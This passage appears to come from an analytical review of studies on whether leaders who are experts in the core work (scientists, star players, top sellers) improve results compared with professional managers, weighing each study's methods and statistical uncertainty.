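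They reported that patents filed abroad rose by 58% and licensing revenue from multinationals by 75%. These figures are changes in natural logarithms multiplied by 100, which understates large increases. A change of 0.58 multiplies the number of patents by e^0.58, or about 1.8, a rise of nearly 80%. The table gives the reported figures, the converted ones and a plausible range for each true effect. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.

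| Result | Reported rise | Converted rise | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed abroad, one year later | 58% | 78% | −1% to +220% |
| Licensing revenue, two years later | 75% | 112% | +9% to +310% |
| Scientist's h-index, two years later | 16% | 17% | +1% to +36% |
| Scientist's articles, two years later | 11% | 12% | −1% to +26% |
| Scientist's citations, two years later | 22% | 25% | −5% to +64% |

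The estimates all point in the same direction, but most are imprecise. The result for patents was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the rise in citations was not significant. Patents filed in India fell by about 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

Choudhury and colleagues also reported that scientists' morale rose by 8.5%, but they measured it by counting positive and negative words in the summaries of research papers. Their software treated "acid" and "decay" as negative words, so a chemist's measured morale could rise just because the chemist changed topics.

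### How far to trust the Indian results

The timing of the changes is the study's main strength. Choudhury and colleagues found no relationship between when a laboratory changed director and its earlier funding, patents or publications, and patenting had not clearly begun to rise in the two years before a new director arrived. They also needed to adjust for lasting differences between laboratories and for the calendar year. Without these adjustments, the estimates for patents and licensing revenue were almost twice as large, perhaps because Mashelkar had filled posts at the more productive laboratories first.

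However, the results depend on how long after the change outcomes are measured. The estimate for patents falls to 0.32 and is no longer significant when they are counted two years after the change instead of one. The estimate for licensing revenue falls to 0.30 when it is measured after one year instead of two. Choudhury and colleagues had reasons for their choices, since companies take time to negotiate licences. But they noted that the results for individual scientists were most significant with the two-year delay they chose, and choosing a delay partly for that reason makes an effect look more certain than it is.

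The Indian study had few laboratories to use as a control group. Of the six without a change of director, four had merged into others, one had closed and one did no active research. After 2000 every remaining laboratory already had a new director, so the comparison relied partly on laboratories that might still have been improving. This may have led the study to underestimate the effect. Muñoz and Otero avoided the problem in Chile by leaving out earlier adopters.

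When Choudhury and colleagues extended the data on individual scientists to cover 1990 to 2016, the estimated effects of the first change on the h-index, articles and citations all became smaller, and none was statistically significant. This analysis no longer adjusted for funding, because they had no funding figures for the later years. The evidence for more patents and licences is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for better science.

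Some of the new patents may also have come from work that scientists had finished under the old directors. One scientist told Choudhury and colleagues that the appointments "immediately unlocked the stock of existing possible patents sitting on the bench". Clearing that backlog would be a real but temporary benefit of changing the director. Patents filed abroad remained about 37% higher in the fourth year, on the same logarithmic scale, which suggests that the backlog was not the whole explanation.

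### Shared aims or scientific standing?

Choudhury and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new directors agreeing with Mashelkar about what the laboratories should do. The history supports this, since the old directors disagreed with the reform and had the authority to block it. Personal ties are a less likely explanation, because in the 17 changes of director for which there was enough information, the new director usually had no closer ethnic, educational or professional connection with Mashelkar than the old one had.

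But the new directors had also published more. Choudhury and colleagues compared 52 of them with nine of the old directors. The new directors had published an average of 112 papers, compared with 66 for the old directors, and had visited about twice as many countries. They had slightly more patents (8.8 versus 7.3) and more awards, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were also three years younger on average.

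Choudhury and colleagues write that the two groups did not differ systematically in most kinds of professional accomplishment, apart from patents and foreign travel. Yet the clearest difference in their comparison was in publications. It is uncertain how much better the new directors were as scientists. The sample of nine is small, and the figures come from CVs and web searches, so they may include papers the directors published after taking over.

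When the first group of new directors left, their successors brought no clear further improvement, which is consistent with either explanation. If shared aims caused the earlier improvement, little should have changed, since both the departing and the arriving directors supported the reform. The same is true if scientific standing was the cause and the successors were about as accomplished as the people they replaced.

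A better test would be whether laboratories improved more when the new director was a much stronger scientist than the old one. Choudhury and colleagues had some of the data for this. They measured directors' scientific quality by the prominence of the journals the directors had published in before their appointment, and found almost no relationship between that quality and how well funded the directors' new laboratories were (a correlation of 0.04). They did not report whether the better scientists achieved more as directors.

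The old directors' laboratories were also bound to look worse on foreign patents and licences, because Mashelkar wanted these and the old directors did not. A director who preferred to develop technology for Indian farmers might have done that well without producing a single foreign patent. The rise in publications suggests that the new directors did more than redirect effort from one goal to another, but this part of the evidence is less certain.

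The study by Choudhury and colleagues does not compare scientists with professional managers. The old directors who resisted the reform were experienced researchers, but they still held back scientists who wanted to patent. Among the directors whose careers could be traced, the share who had spent their whole career in the council's laboratories rose from 45% before Mashelkar to 63% afterwards.

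## Being good at the work and being good at managing it

It is hard to tell whether a laboratory does well because its head understands the research or because the head manages people well. The two skills are easier to separate in simpler settings. Experimenters can test people on a task before putting some of them in charge of it, companies have data on how much their sales managers sold before promotion, and sports leagues keep records of how well coaches performed as players.

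### Managers assigned to teams at random

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the University of Essex with 555 people, whose average age was 25. Everyone first took short individual tests of numerical, spatial and analytical reasoning. They then worked in teams of three, one manager and two workers, on problems of the same kinds. A team's score was its lowest score across the three kinds of problem, so a team with 12, 10 and 3 points scored 3.

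Managers solved problems too, but they also decided who worked on what, and could change the assignments at any time. They could see the team's overall score but not which kind of problem was holding it back, so they had to ask the workers.

Weidmann and colleagues had each manager lead four different, randomly assembled teams. They used the individual tests to predict each team's score, then compared the prediction with the actual score. Suppose one manager's teams beat their predictions by 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, while another's differ from theirs by +3, −3, +2 and −2. The first manager seems to add about 1.5 points to any team. The second averages zero, and the variation is probably luck. Because the teams were random, no manager could look good by attracting better workers, a selection effect that influences most studies of hospitals and universities.

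Managers made a consistent difference. A manager who was one SD better at managing raised the team's score by 0.22 SDs (p = 0.03), on top of any contribution from the manager's own skill at the problems. Teams also scored 0.21 SDs higher for each SD of that skill, and 0.27 SDs higher for each SD of the two workers' average skill.

A rough calculation suggests that managers who were good at the problems helped mainly by solving them. Making one of the two workers an SD better raises the pair's average skill by half an individual SD, which is about 0.7 SDs of the pair average because averages vary less than individual skill. That would raise the team's score by 0.7 × 0.27, or about 0.19 SDs, almost the same as the 0.21 for a manager who is an SD better at the problems. If being good at the problems had also made people better at directing others, the figure for managers should have been clearly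 higher.

But the experiment gave expertise little chance to help in that way. Managers had a list of each team member's score on each test, so they did not need to understand spatial reasoning to see who was good at it. A hospital manager who wants to know which surgeon is best has no such list. The problems also required no specialist training, so none of the participants was an expert or an outsider.

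The workers' pay may have made managing look more important than it usually is. Workers received the same fee however well the team did, while managers could earn a bonus, so it was largely up to the manager to keep everyone trying. Weidmann and colleagues found that good managers motivated their teams, watched for the problems that were holding the score back and matched people to tasks, though matching mattered less than the other two. Managers who were one standard deviation better than average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others.

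The comparison between managers and workers has changed across versions of the study. *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024) reported that good managers had roughly twice the impact of good workers. By 2025, the study put their impact at about equal. The abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), calls managers' contributions "crucial" but does not compare them with workers'. Researchers have also run a similar test of leaders with AI agents as the team members.

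### People who want to be in charge

Before the teams formed, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager, knowing that both roles paid the same on average. In 19 sessions a lottery chose the managers, and in 20 the people who wanted the job most got it. Teams led by these volunteers scored 0.13 SDs lower than teams led by lottery winners (p = 0.09). Adjusting for the teams' skills and other characteristics shrank the gap to about 0.10 SDs, which could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that volunteers were worse is weak, but they were probably not better, even though they had been told to choose the role that best fitted their skills.

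Overconfidence is one possible reason. People who were keen to manage overrated their own performance more than others did. Among the volunteers, those who described themselves as good with people did worse on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −0.37). Volunteers who called themselves extraverts also got less out of their teams (−0.23), but there was no clear link among the lottery winners. Weidmann and colleagues suggest that overconfident managers pay too much attention to their own behaviour and too little to their teams, but they did not test this directly.

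In most organisations people have to apply to become managers, so this problem could affect both surgeons and health administrators who want to run a hospital. It may affect university departments less, because many academics who chair them did not want the job.

### Skill at allocating people and resources

Two of the tests given before the experiment predicted which lottery winners would manage well. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.22 with management skill. Economic decision-making, the ability to allocate limited resources well, had a correlation of 0.23. Age, sex, work experience and personality did not clearly predict management skill.

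Weidmann and colleagues measured economic decision-making with the Assignment Game, developed by Caplin and colleagues. Players have to keep track of many numbers and grasp comparative advantage. For example, suppose that in an hour Ann can solve 10 numerical or 8 spatial problems, and Ben can solve 6 numerical or 2 spatial ones. If each spends an hour on a different kind, Ann should take the spatial problems, even though she is better at numerical ones, because together they then solve 8 + 6 = 14 problems. With the assignments swapped, they solve only 10 + 2 = 12.

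A correlation of 0.23 is useful but modest, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between managers. The test also did not clearly predict success among the volunteers (0.10).

Weidmann and colleagues then used the lottery winners' results to simulate different ways of choosing managers. Choosing the top third by economic decision-making scores produced better managers than choosing the top third by skill at the problems. But this comparison is unfair to people who are good at the work, because the measure of management skill excluded whatever the managers' own skill at the problems added to the team's score.

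The experiment seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory. Weidmann and colleagues found 73 of the managers on LinkedIn, and those who had managed one SD better in the experiment had received 0.16 more promotions a year, when the average was 0.25. But employers don't always promote the people who would manage best, so promotions are only indirect evidence of management skill.

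### Managers of grocery stores

Weidmann and colleagues also studied a South American grocery chain that regularly moves managers between its stores. They used these moves to estimate each manager's quality, much as Bertrand and Schoar did with company executives. When a store got a manager better than its previous ones, sales were about 13% higher four months later. These managers were on average about half an SD better, so a full SD would be worth about 25% more in sales (plausibly anywhere from 13% to 37%), or $4.1 million a year for each store.

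This estimate is less reliable than the experiment. The study rated managers by sales in the stores they ran, so sales were likely to look higher after a "good" manager arrived, even if the real cause was a new housing development nearby. Janke and colleagues found the same kind of problem in data on English hospitals, where chief executives appeared to affect results even when they were matched to hospitals at random on a computer. Only 13% of the 225 managers in the survey had worked in more than one store. The company says it moves managers mainly to develop their careers, and sales showed no clear trends before the moves, but the moves were not random. The data also cover February 2020 to May 2022, when the pandemic could have affected some stores much more than others.

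The managers' test scores give a better idea of what a company could gain by choosing managers differently. Among 94 managers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on economic decision-making had about 5% higher sales. Fluid intelligence, which had predicted success in the experiment, was not clearly related to sales. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a store that chose its next manager from the top third on economic decision-making would sell about 4.6% more, which is a large gain for a short test but much smaller than 25%.

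Weidmann and colleagues did not measure how well the managers could stock shelves or serve customers, so neither figure shows whether a store manager needs to be good at the shop's work.

### Top sellers who become managers

Sales figures let researchers compare how well people sold with how well they later managed other salespeople. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, of whom 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011. The Peter Principle, from a satirical book of 1969, is the idea that employees are promoted until they reach a job they are bad at. The paper uses the term to describe firms promoting the best workers over those who would make the best managers.

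The firms favoured good sellers when promoting. A salesperson who sold twice as much as another was about 32% more likely to become a manager in a given month, and the top seller in a team was about three times as likely as average.

Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by tracking how workers' sales changed when the workers moved from one manager to another. Each worker sold about 6.1% less under a manager who had sold twice as much before promotion. A typical manager had five subordinates, so the team's total loss was almost a third of one worker's sales. The true loss per worker could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12%. Past sales accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how good the managers were, so many top sellers managed well.

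This does not mean being good at selling makes people worse managers. Suppose a firm scores its staff out of 10 for selling and for leadership, and promotes anyone whose total is at least 11. Someone with 9 for selling needs only 2 for leadership, but someone with 5 for selling needs 6. The best sellers among the new managers will tend to be the worst leaders, even if the two skills are unrelated among the staff as a whole. Weidmann and colleagues make the same point and think giving a manager more skill at the work would probably help.

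Benson and colleagues looked for this lower standard by studying people who probably became managers only because their firm was promoting unusually many people that month. Those from the bottom third for sales were much better managers than those from the top third (p = 0.004). The firms had evidently accepted less management ability from their best sellers.

Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates' sales could have been about 30% higher if the firms had promoted the person on each team with the best predicted management ability. Even promoting people at random would have been slightly better than the firms' actual choices.

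The firms may still have had good reasons to promote their best sellers. The chance of promotion encourages people to sell more, and passing over the best sellers can drive them away. Workers who had outsold a promoted colleague were about 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm a year later. Firms where managers had larger teams gave less weight to sales when choosing managers, perhaps because a bad manager does more damage with a larger team.

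Experience of working with others may be a better guide than sales to who will manage well. Salespeople who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers. The firms were more likely to promote those who always worked alone, but these people tended to become worse managers. The statistical evidence for these links was weaker, though, and the link with shared credit was no longer significant when Benson and colleagues looked only at people who had narrowly won promotion.

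Everyone in the main comparison had worked in sales, including the managers who had sold the least. The study is therefore evidence against choosing managers by their sales alone, but it doesn't support hiring professional managers who have never sold anything.

### Basketball coaches who had been stars

Evidence from sport gives more support to the case for expert leaders. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American professional league, between 1996 and 2003. They divided the coaches into those who had never played in the NBA, those who had, and those who had been all-stars, the players picked for the league's annual showcase game. The table shows how often each group's teams won.

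| Coach's playing career | All seasons | Season before a new coach | New coach's first season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 44.5% | 40.4% | 35.4% |
| Played but was never an all-star | 48.8% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| Was an all-star | 53.3% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

Former all-stars tended to take over better teams, which explains part of their advantage. But their teams also improved by about 3 percentage points in the first season, while the teams of new coaches who had never played in the NBA got worse by 5 percentage points. These groups are small, with 13 new coaches who had been all-stars and 17 who had never played, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In the new coach's second season, the teams whose coaches had never played won 46.2% of their games, more than before they changed coaches.

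Goodall and colleagues also compared teams that spent similar amounts on players, since better-paid teams are usually better. Among these, teams coached by a former all-star won 6 to 11 percentage points more of their games, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for, which is about five to nine extra wins in an 82-game season. The number of times a coach had been an all-star predicted success more consistently than the number of seasons the coach had played, so excellence as a player seemed to matter more than playing experience.

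All-stars did better than other coaches, even though selection could have worked against them, as it did against top sellers. Owners may hire famous players without asking for much evidence that they can coach, while others have to earn the job by coaching well elsewhere. But expertise in playing may not explain the result. Owners who hire a star may also be more determined to win in other ways, and a star might attract good players who would otherwise cost more. Goodall and colleagues also could not rule out that a trait such as tenacity makes people good at both playing and coaching.

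Berri, Leeds and colleagues found in *The Role of Managers in Team Performance* that most NBA coaches had no statistically significant effect on their players or teams, and that several successful coaches owed their records to talented players. This is compatible with an average difference between groups of coaches, which is easier to detect than the effect of any one coach. But it suggests caution about an advantage as large as nine wins a season.

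The coaches who had never played in the NBA also had experience in basketball. Coaches could reach the NBA by coaching college teams, working in other professional leagues or serving as assistants, and Goodall and colleagues adjusted for all three kinds of experience in some of their analyses.

### The heads of Formula One teams

Formula One motor racing allows a rare comparison between leaders from inside and outside the field. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) covers 141 team principals, the people who run racing teams, from 1950 to 2011. It classifies 42 as managers, who had usually spent most of their careers in other industries and knew little about racing. The rest had been drivers, mechanics or engineers with university degrees.

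Cars from teams run by former drivers finished in the top three in 17% of their entries, compared with 16% for former mechanics, 12% for managers and 8% for engineers. Teams run by former drivers or mechanics still did better than the others after Goodall and Pogrebna adjusted for the team, the circuit, the year and the number of cars in the race. In an article about the study, *How to stay in pole position*, Goodall writes that teams whose principals had driven competitively for ten years had a 16% higher chance of doing well in a race than those whose principals had never done so.

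The adjustment for the team matters because famous teams such as Ferrari have more money and better facilities. It does not account for changes within a team, such as a new sponsor who pays for a faster car and also brings in a new principal. Goodall and Pogrebna had budgets for only two seasons, though including them did not change the main result. The simplest analysis also treated each of the 17,725 car entries as a separate piece of evidence, but many came from the same principals, so there were fewer independent cases than entries.

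The core work of a racing team is also debatable. Goodall and Pogrebna say it is winning races, and count drivers as the greatest experts. But a team also designs and builds its car. If that is the core work, the engineers should have had a large advantage, yet they did worse than managers from other industries. Mechanics, most of whom had never raced, did almost as well as drivers, so long experience of working at the track may have mattered more than skill at driving.

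### Google's study of its managers

Google, by contrast, ranked having the technical skills to advise the team last in importance among eight marks of a good manager. Being a good coach came first. The list came from Project Oxygen, which Google's personnel department began in 2009, using performance reviews, employee surveys and interviews to find out what distinguished the company's best managers from its worst. Laszlo Bock, who ran the department, told the *New York Times* in 2011 that Google had always believed a manager of engineers should know at least as much as the engineers.

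However, Google's engineering managers were engineers themselves, so the study could not show what would happen if someone without technical training took over. Technical skill also made the list, though it came last. Goodall and Pogrebna cite surveys in which workers with technically competent bosses were more satisfied with their jobs.

A calculation shows how a skill can be essential but still rank last. Suppose a team's performance is the average of its manager's scores for technical skill and people skills, each out of 100. If all the managers score between 80 and 90 for technical skill, differences in that skill change performance by at most 5 points. If they score between 20 and 90 for people skills, those differences change it by up to 35 points. Researchers studying these managers would conclude that people skills matter far more. But replacing a manager who scores 85 for technical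 skill with one who scores 5 and has the same people skills would lower the team's performance by 40 points.

### Why the results differ

The narrow range of technical skill could explain Google's result, but not the sales result. Among salespeople at the same firm, someone at the 75th percentile sold about 11 times as much as someone at the 25th. Some of that gap came from differences in their territories and products, but the firms clearly had both strong and weak sellers to choose from.

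A better explanation for the sales result, besides the firms' lower standards for star sellers, is that managing a sales team has little in common with selling. Sales managers spend most of their time reviewing and coaching staff, planning, and doing administrative work. They set targets, divide up territories and read market research, and usually leave the selling to others. Someone who is brilliant at winning over customers may have no special talent for these tasks.

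A basketball coach's job is closer to playing, since coaches choose tactics, decide who plays and correct players' mistakes. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald cite a study of Pat Summitt, a celebrated college coach, which found that 48% of the 3,296 coaching actions it recorded were instruction. Formula One principals also choose the drivers and have the final say on tactics during a race. The table compares the settings in which researchers or companies have looked at skill in the work.

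| Setting | What the leader mainly does | Least expert leaders in the comparison | Did skill at the work help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essex experiment | Solves problems and assigns them | People who were bad at the problems | Yes, about as much as in a worker |
| Sales teams | Sets targets, plans and coaches | Weaker salespeople | No, star sellers did worse on average |
| Basketball | Chooses players and tactics, and teaches | Coaches from outside the NBA | Yes |
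| Formula One | Sets strategy, chooses drivers and tactics | Managers from other industries | Yes for drivers and mechanics, no for engineers |
| Google | Coaches and advises engineers | Less skilled engineers | Somewhat |

Some companies seem to consider how similar the new job is to the current one when they promote people. Benson and colleagues cite research by Grabner and Moers at a bank that gave less weight to current performance when the new job involved different tasks.

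No one has tested this explanation across all these settings, and it doesn't fit every result. Formula One principals usually control technical matters, so engineers should have found the job familiar. The explanation also fits poorly with Goodall's result for highly cited vice-chancellors, as does Mann's theory of management levels.

If the explanation is broadly right, research skill should help most in jobs where the leader chooses experiments and judges results. But even a leader who mainly allocates people and money has to know who is good at what. The managers in Essex could see this from a list of test scores, whereas the head of a laboratory usually has to work it out from the research.

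## How a leader's expertise could improve results

Expert leaders might improve results in several ways, and which of these is at work affects whether other leaders could do the same. If an eminent scientist runs a laboratory well because of good judgement about experiments, a professional manager might be able to get that judgement from an adviser. An adviser would be less help if the staff refuse to follow anyone who has not done research. If the main benefit is that a famous name attracts applicants, the laboratory might gain as much by making the scientist a figurehead.

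### What university leaders told Goodall

In 2005 and 2006 Goodall asked 26 current and former academic leaders in Britain and the United States for explanations; 19 of them had run universities. Four answers came up repeatedly: eminent scholars had more credibility with academic staff, their understanding of research guided their strategy, they could set a high standard because they had met it themselves, and their appointment signalled that the university valued research.

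These interviews are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence that scholars make better leaders. Most of the 26 leaders were scholars, so Goodall was largely asking scholars why scholars should lead. Some leaders came from outside academia, but only those with traditional academic backgrounds stressed credibility. Goodall did not interview the staff who were said to respect scholars more.

Goodall took notes by hand, expecting leaders to speak more freely without a recorder, so nobody can check the quotations. For one of the 26 leaders, the president of Princeton, she relied on comments to a student newspaper. She got the idea for the research from working closely with university leaders, one a distinguished scholar and another who had given up research early. In a presentation of the work, she warned that leadership research relies too much on anecdotes and that researchers often get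 too close to their subjects.

Goodall's 2012 theory of expert leadership turns these explanations into predictions for others to test. It also predicts that expert leaders hire better people, create better working conditions and take a longer view. In *Make Your Experts Your Leaders*, a popular essay, Goodall writes more confidently that organisations led by specialists do better "across all types of businesses". There is much less evidence about how expert leaders improve results than about whether they do.

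### Credibility and knowledge

One dean told Goodall that being a good scholar made it possible to look a Nobel or Pulitzer Prize winner in the eye. A British university head found it useful to have been an expert when staff said they couldn't do something or complained about having to raise research money. Expertise may have given this leader credibility, so that staff backed down out of respect for the leader's record. It may also have given the leader enough knowledge to tell a real obstacle from an excuse.

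An experiment could isolate the effect of a leader's credibility. Researchers could show academics a plan for their department, telling some that a distinguished scholar wrote it and others that a professional manager did. If the academics were more willing to follow the scholar's plan, credibility would have to be the reason, because the plan was the same. Goodall's only evidence that credibility matters is what leaders themselves say. The results from Chile suggest that a lack of medical credibility is not always a serious handicap.

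To show that knowledge improves strategy, researchers would have to find that experts make different decisions and that those decisions lead to better results. There is some evidence that the decisions differ. Goodall cites Barker and Mueller (2002), who found that companies spent more on research and development when the chief executive had an advanced degree in science, but that advanced degrees in business or law made no difference.

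However, a company that plans to do more research may choose a scientist to run it, and spending more does not guarantee more discoveries. Goodall also sees research spending as a sign that experts take a longer view than generalists, since research takes years to produce results. But scientists may spend too much on research because they like it, just as surgeons may favour surgery.

A leader may be able to delegate some of the work that requires expertise, judging by the British universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001. Distinguished scholars led all of the top five. But at Cardiff the vice-chancellor, a chemist, worked with an eminent psychologist who was deputy vice-chancellor for research. At Bristol the vice-chancellor, a mathematician, appointed an eminent geographer who chaired the university's research assessment panel in the years when Bristol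 improved most. If these colleagues were responsible for the gains, a professional manager who appointed them might have done as well, but would still have had to know whom to appoint.

### Standards and signals

A former vice-chancellor asked Goodall, "How can you exhort others if you haven't done it yourself?" Some university heads still published, partly to set an example. One said academics found it hard to complain about combining research with administration when their vice-chancellor did both.

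If leaders raise standards in this way, the people already working for them should improve. Research on star professors suggests that example alone is not enough. In a study described by Inside Higher Ed, the arrival of a star did not make existing members of the department more productive, and made some of them less so. Researchers who joined after the star did become more productive. But the stars did not necessarily have authority over their colleagues. A head of department can also enforce standards, for example by turning down a weak candidate for promotion, and the study does not rule out that this has an effect.

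It is also unclear whether leaders must keep doing research or only need to have done it well. In VoxEU's *Do we need highly cited departmental chairs*, Goodall and colleagues note that universities often appoint chairs whose research has declined or who had put less effort into it, and suggest that this may be a mistake. But they measured eminence by papers from before the appointment. A better test of whether a chair's example improves results would compare chairs whose earlier work was equally well cited, but only some of whom were still publishing.

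If appointing a scholar works as a signal, some benefits should appear before the new leader has had time to change anything. For instance, applications and donations might rise soon after the announcement. Fundraisers told Goodall that noted scholars speak about their work with a passion that can motivate donors. The universities with the most-cited leaders are also the richest, though this could be a selection effect.

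Signalling also makes Goodall's statistical results harder to interpret. A governing body might appoint a distinguished scholar to show that it is about to spend more on research. If research then improved, the improvement would be attributed to the scholar even though the extra money might have caused it. Goodall adjusted for each university's income at the start of the period, but that would not account for a later increase.

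### Hiring

Many of the leaders told Goodall that they spent much of their time recruiting people and trying to keep them. An expert could help by attracting stronger applicants or by recognising the best people among those who apply. Researchers could tell these two effects apart with records of job applications, but Goodall had no such records.

Goodall's evidence on how leaders choose people is Baker and Cooper (2005), which found that school principals who had attended more selective universities were more likely to hire teachers with strong academic backgrounds. But those principals may have worked at schools that such teachers already wanted to join, or may have preferred people like themselves. Goodall accepts that a preference for similar people can lead to discrimination, but argues that it can help when the leader is outstanding.

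*A Theory Exploring How Expert Leaders Influence Performance in Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Goodall and Bäker, 2014) quotes a saying, attributed to the mathematician André Weil, that first-rate people hire first-rate people, while second-rate people hire third-rate ones. Nobody seems to have tested this among university leaders. Several university heads Goodall interviewed recommended putting the best scholars on hiring panels, which a non-expert leader could also do.

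Better hiring can raise a university's grades without improving research overall. If one university recruits a productive chemist from another, it gains roughly what the other loses. Leaders can also change the grades by deciding which researchers are assessed. One vice-chancellor told Goodall that the research assessment was very important in decisions about severance and early retirement, and that the university decided centrally whose work to submit. Some of the gains under eminent vice-chancellors may have come from decisions like these.

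### Choosing between ten proposals

Whoever hires people or funds projects has to judge them before knowing the results. Goodall relies on a review by Mumford and colleagues (2002), which concluded that only people with similar skills can properly evaluate creative people and their ideas.

Suppose the head of a laboratory can fund one of ten proposals and picks the one they rate highest. Their judgement accuracy is the correlation between their ratings and the proposals' true quality. It is 1 if the ratings are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guesses.

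If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten proposals will on average be 1.54 SDs better than a typical one. A head with perfect judgement would always find it. With less accurate ratings, the top-rated proposal owes part of its rating to error, and its true quality is on average closer to that of a typical proposal:

expected quality of the pick = judgement accuracy × 1.54 SDs

A head with an accuracy of 0.8 therefore picks a proposal that is on average 1.23 SDs better than a typical one, while a head with an accuracy of 0.3 picks one only 0.46 SDs better. These accuracies are invented to illustrate how much a leader with poorer judgement has to make up for. The less accurate head might be better at attracting scientists or protecting their time, and so receive better proposals. But those proposals would have to be more than 0.77 SDs better on average for this head to get the better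 result, which means that a typical one would have to be better than about 78% of those the more accurate head receives.

A leader's judgement matters more when there are more proposals to choose from. With three proposals, the multiplier falls from 1.54 to 0.85, and the gap between the two heads shrinks to 0.42 SDs. With a hundred, the multiplier rises to 2.51 and the gap grows to 1.25 SDs.

The calculation assumes that scientists do not shape their proposals to please the judge. But they may learn what impresses the head and exaggerate it, and those with the weakest proposals have the most to gain. Suppose the expert detects most of the exaggeration, so the expert's accuracy falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. The other head is easier to fool, and that head's accuracy falls from 0.3 to −0.2, which means that worse proposals tend to look better. The expert's pick is now 1.08 SDs better than a typical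 proposal, while the other head's is 0.31 SDs worse than if that head had chosen at random. The other head's proposals would have to be about 1.4 SDs better on average for the two picks to be equally good.

Scientists can also exploit an expert's preferences by writing proposals that support a theory the head is known to believe in. Suppose this lowers the expert's accuracy to 0.4, while a manager with no favourite theory stays at 0.3. The expert's advantage is then only 0.15 SDs, which a good manager could more easily make up in other ways. Managers may also be able to improve their accuracy by asking independent specialists to rate the proposals.

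### Job satisfaction and working conditions

Goodall predicts that expert leaders, because they know what the work requires, will give staff more freedom and monitor them less. She argues that professional managers may fall back on the procedures they learned in training. Researchers could test this by recording workloads, procedures and time for research before and after a change of leader. Goodall and her co-authors have instead asked staff how satisfied they are.

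*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) draws on surveys of workers in many occupations. The table compares the job satisfaction of workers who gave the lowest and highest answers about their supervisors, adjusted for pay, education and other factors. The figures are calculated from the published estimates, and the last is approximate.

| Statement about the supervisor | Answers | Difference in job satisfaction |
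|---|---|---|
| Worked up through the ranks, or started or owns the company | 6,298 in the US, 1990 | 0.06 SDs |
| Could do the worker's job | 1,604 in Britain, 2000 | 0.15 SDs |
| Knows their own job well | The same 1,604 | 0.76 SDs |
| Is competent in doing the job | 27,537 in the US, 1979–1988 | 0.79 SDs |
| Is competent in doing the job (workers who stayed in the same job) | 3,275 in the US, 1979–1982 | 0.48 SDs |

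Artz and colleagues conclude that a boss's technical competence is the strongest single predictor of job satisfaction. But satisfaction differed most with how well supervisors did their own job, which includes organising work and dealing with people. It differed much less with whether the supervisor could do the worker's job, which is a better measure of expertise in the work itself. The results are therefore better evidence that workers like good supervisors than that they like expert ones.

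The last comparison in the table is the most useful for judging cause and effect because it follows the same people in the same jobs. Differences in how cheerful workers generally are, or moves to better companies, cannot explain its result. But Artz and colleagues acknowledge that a worker who becomes unhappy for some other reason may rate both the job and the supervisor lower.

Workers with competent supervisors were also more likely to say they had the chance to do what they do best. This fits the experiment at Essex, where good managers matched people to tasks, but it has the same problem with mood.

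Bäker and Goodall (2020), in *Feline Followers and "Umbrella Carriers"*, measured expertise in the core work more directly by asking 487 academics at British research universities and 128 in Sweden to rate their head of department's strength as a researcher. Those who rated the head "highly-distinguished" were 0.71 standard deviations more satisfied with their jobs than those who rated the head average or worse, and the difference for heads rated "distinguished" was 0.48. Adjusting for general life satisfaction reduced these differences to 0.57 and 0.40. Academics with distinguished heads had also thought less about leaving.

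Bäker and Goodall write that the head's research strength explained up to 66% of the "explainable variance" in satisfaction, meaning the variation that their whole analysis could account for. The whole analysis accounted for only about 15% of the total variation, and the head's research strength for about 7 percentage points of the total. When they included satisfaction with life in the analysis, the head's share of the explained variation fell to 22% at most.

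To explain the link, Bäker and Goodall draw on interviews by Gjerde and Alvesson (2020), in which some heads of department in British business schools said they protected their staff from senior management's demands. Bäker and Goodall suggest that strong researchers do more of this because they still think of themselves mainly as academics. Their survey could not test this explanation. Academics with distinguished heads were more satisfied with a group of working conditions that included research time, teaching load and administration, but a well-funded department might offer those conditions under any head and also recruit a distinguished one more easily.

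The survey was anonymous, so Bäker and Goodall did not know which department anyone worked in and could not compare successive heads of the same department. As a check on individual bias, they replaced each academic's rating of the head with the average rating from respondents in the same country and broad field whose heads were of the same sex and had served for a similar time. The average ratings were still linked to overall satisfaction, but many of those respondents must have been rating heads of other departments, so the check provides little evidence about any particular head.

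Satisfied staff are not necessarily productive, because a head who asks little of academics may be popular, while setting a higher standard may make some of them less comfortable. The fall in doctors' turnover in Chile also suggests that specialists don't always need an expert in charge to want to stay.

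## Leading people who know more than the leader

A chemist who runs a university with forty departments lacks expertise in thirty-nine of them, only one fewer than a professional manager would. When a historian applies for a post, the chemist can count the candidate's books and citations but cannot tell whether the candidate has misread the sources, which a historian of the same period might notice.

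An expert leader has almost no advantage by this count, but it leaves out what a chemist may know about research in general, such as how long good work takes or how researchers disguise weak results. It also leaves out what a manager can learn from years of talking to researchers. Sociologists have named both kinds of knowledge.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Collins and Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work knowledgeably without being able to do it.

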